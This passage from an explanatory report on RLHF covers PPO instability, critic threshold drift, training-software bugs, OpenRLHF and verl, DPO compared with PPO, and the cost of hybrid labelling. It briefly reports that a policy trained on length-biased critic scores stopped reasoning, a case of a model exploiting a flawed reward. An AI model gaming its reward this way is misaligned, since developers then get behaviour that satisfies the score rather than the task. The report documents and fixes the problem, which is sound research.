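Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this threshold drift in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a critic to predict whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct, then used it as the reward. Across nine versions saved during training, the best threshold for separating correct from incorrect solutions ranged from 0.462 to 1.082. Later versions ranked solutions better, so a model can improve while its old threshold becomes wrong.

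Li and colleagues also found that the critic gave longer solutions lower scores even when they were equally correct, and a policy trained directly on these scores stopped reasoning. They fixed this by correcting the scores for length and giving a reward of only 0 or 1, with a threshold fitted to 512 outputs from the starting policy. A program could check those outputs, but people would have to judge outputs in a preference task.

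### How fragile PPO is

Researchers widely report that PPO is hard to tune. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) calls it highly sensitive to its settings and describes extensive searches for good ones. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) found DPO relatively stable across settings, while PPO and a variant without a critic needed more careful tuning.

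Li and colleagues trace much of the instability to how the policy is updated. In their early runs, they collected batches of 256 to 1,024 outputs and made 2 to 16 updates on each. The policy's outputs either became almost identical or grew steadily more random. With one update per full batch, training stayed stable for hundreds of steps. This suggests that developers can avoid some of PPO's failures with this simple change, although the tests covered only maths problems with checkable answers.

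Many recent reasoning models are trained without a critic, partly because researchers considered critics unreliable. Yet Hou and colleagues found training without a critic less stable than PPO, and had to shrink negative rewards to stabilize it. These results may not conflict, since small choices elsewhere in the method can determine which version works.

Ordinary software faults can look like weaknesses of the algorithm. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained models with 70 to 410 million parameters and found three recurring failures:

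- The software sometimes froze the weights that PPO was supposed to train. The policy kept generating outputs and the program kept calculating losses, but nothing changed.
- Low-precision arithmetic made the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities exceed a million in models with fewer than 200 million parameters. The ratio should start near 1.
- Extreme rewards pushed the policy into incoherent text.

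They fixed the first failure by merging the earlier training into the model and attaching new trainable weights, and the second by using more precise arithmetic. For the third, they limited extreme rewards, skipped unstable batches and restored saved weights after numerical errors. The arithmetic problem was specific to very small models, but any team could leave weights frozen by mistake. A developer testing a hybrid method might then conclude that its labels were useless when the policy had never trained on them. Comparing the weights before and after an update would show this immediately.

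Hybrid methods are even harder to reproduce. Asghari and colleagues developed their algorithms through trial and error, and state that they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. Another team would have to repeat some of that trial and error. Releasing the code may not be enough either, since researchers have failed to reproduce ICM with its published code.

### What software has made easier

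*Efficient RLHF* (2023) skipped a comparison with full PPO training because of its "extreme cost", and trained only small sets of added weights. OpenRLHF, which Hu and colleagues released in 2024, made full PPO training faster. It places the four models on separate GPUs and generates outputs with vLLM, a fast text-generation program. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it processed 1,024 prompts in 4,489 seconds, compared with 10,407 seconds for an optimised version of an older system, DeepSpeed-Chat. It also includes 11 techniques for stabilising PPO, such as starting the critic from the reward model's weights and keeping the policy fixed while the critic first learns.

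HybridFlow, released as verl, reduces the data moved between GPUs when a system switches between training and generation. The two stages work best with the model divided across GPUs in different ways, and switching can mean moving 140 GB of weights in every iteration for a 70-billion-parameter model. verl also lets a developer change the algorithm in a few lines of code. Sheng and colleagues measured 1.5 to 20.6 times the throughput of earlier systems. Each team tested its own software, so these comparisons probably favour it.

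By 2026, teams no longer need to build their own distributed system to run PPO. Li and colleagues, most of them at universities, used the verl library for their experiments, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes vLLM as the generation engine for two other popular libraries, OpenRLHF and TRL. But *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) still found large-scale reinforcement learning challenging with these tools. *OPPO* (2025) reports that running PPO's stages at the same time to keep GPUs busy can harm training, which limits the gains from better scheduling.

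The software mainly solves computing problems. The features Hu and colleagues list for OpenRLHF cover model sizes, training algorithms and speed, but not scheduling annotators, tracking where labels came from or auditing machine labels. A team that wants a hybrid method will probably have to build many of the tools for these tasks itself.

### The case for a simpler pipeline

In the example above, DPO needs half the memory, and it requires no generation during training. Hou and colleagues report that methods of this kind became popular with open-source developers because they are simple and stable, and that Meta describes using only DPO at this stage for Llama 3. Hu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO, each against a supervised model, on 160 prompts. PPO won 63.5% of the time and DPO 60.1%, each with a standard error of 3.8 points, so the test was too small to show a difference between them.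 Hou and colleagues also cite research in which carefully tuned PPO clearly beat DPO.

Developers who choose DPO can still reduce the number of human labels they need. Xu and colleagues trained their final policies with DPO on the labels that RLTHF produced, and earlier tests of pseudo-labelling also used DPO. These methods produce an ordinary set of labelled pairs, which a developer can inspect before training. If the result is poor, the developer can train on the human labels alone to see whether the machine labels caused the problem.

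An off-the-shelf reward model saves even more work. Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, has already been trained on millions of sorted comparisons. A developer can use it to pick the best of several answers and fine-tune on those picks, without collecting any labels or running PPO. But a public reward model isn't trained on a company's own standards, and it may be unreliable on outputs unlike those in its training data. A few hundred human labels on the company's own outputs would show whether either problem is serious.

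Asghari and colleagues' results are the main evidence against dropping the reward model. They tried updating the policy directly from incoming choices, and even their best version was not competitive with online RLHF. A reward model lets their algorithm pick the best and worst of 16 answers and train the policy on prompts that nobody has labelled.

This is a good reason to keep a reward model when labels arrive continuously, but it doesn't show that DPO is worse in general. The version without a reward model still did somewhat better than their offline RLHF, which had one. The reward model's advantage could also be smaller with real people, because they don't choose exactly as the reward model assumes, while the simulated judge did.

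### When the savings cover the cost

If a hybrid method reduces the number of labels from 200,000 to 20,000, it saves 180,000 labels. At $1.30 each, that is $234,000 per round. The other costs depend on the team, so these figures are only assumptions:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Building the system (two engineers for four months, at $25,000 a month each) | $200,000, once |
| Running and maintaining it (one engineer for a month) | $25,000 per round |
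| Extra computing | $5,000 per round |
| Audit with 500 human labels | $650 per round |

The net saving is about $203,000 per round, so the system pays for itself at the end of the first round with about $3,000 to spare. In general,

rounds to break even = building cost / (labels saved × price per label − running costs)

The price of a label matters more than the exact gain in efficiency. A fivefold reduction saves 160,000 labels, only 11% fewer than a tenfold reduction. Even halving the number of labels saves 100,000. The next table shows the saving per round, after running costs but before the cost of building the system. Ten cents is the lowest price Liu and colleagues estimated for Skywork-Reward-V2, and $50 is the price of the specialist comparison in the earlier example.

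| Price per label | Ten times fewer labels | Half as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | −$12,000 | −$20,000 |
| $1.30 | $203,000 | $99,000 |
| $50 | $8.9 million | $4.9 million |

At 10 cents per label, the method loses money in every round. At $1.30 with half as many labels, it takes just over two rounds to break even. At $50, it pays for itself immediately, though few developers would spend $10 million on 200,000 specialist labels. If the method halves the number of labels and the team uses it only once, it breaks even on a project that would otherwise need about 10,000 labels at $50 or 355,000 at $1.30.

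Online methods can cost more if annotators are paid to wait while the computers prepare the next pairs. If the wait takes as long as the judging, each label costs twice as much. For 20,000 labels, that adds $26,000 at $1.30 per label and $1 million at $50 per label. A vendor could avoid much of this cost by giving annotators other work while they wait.

The calculation also assumes that the alternative is to buy 200,000 labels on the starting model's outputs. A developer that already collects labels in several rounds would save less. If it needs only 100,000 labels to reach the same quality, the hybrid method saves 80,000 labels. At $1.30 per label, the net saving falls to about $73,000 per round, and the system takes nearly three rounds to break even. If a judge model's labels are good enough on their own, 200,000 of them cost under $2,000 at Lambert's prices, which leaves little for the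 hybrid method to save.

Large developers that train new models regularly, pay for specialists and already run online reinforcement learning have the most to gain from hybrid methods. They can spread the cost of building the system over many rounds, and they have the staff to investigate failures. Lambert stresses that training and evaluation systems must be ready before the first human labels arrive. This is a bigger obstacle for a team new to RLHF.

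A full hybrid system is hard to justify for a small team with one model and an ordinary chat or summarisation task. DPO on machine labels, or an off-the-shelf reward model, is cheaper to run and easier to debug, and the team can use its human labels to check the result. A small team in medicine or law may not be able to afford even a few thousand expert labels. It would do better to have a judge model label most pairs, have experts correct a selected few plus a random sample, and then train with DPO. This saves expert time without requiring PPO or a system that waits for new labels every few minutes.
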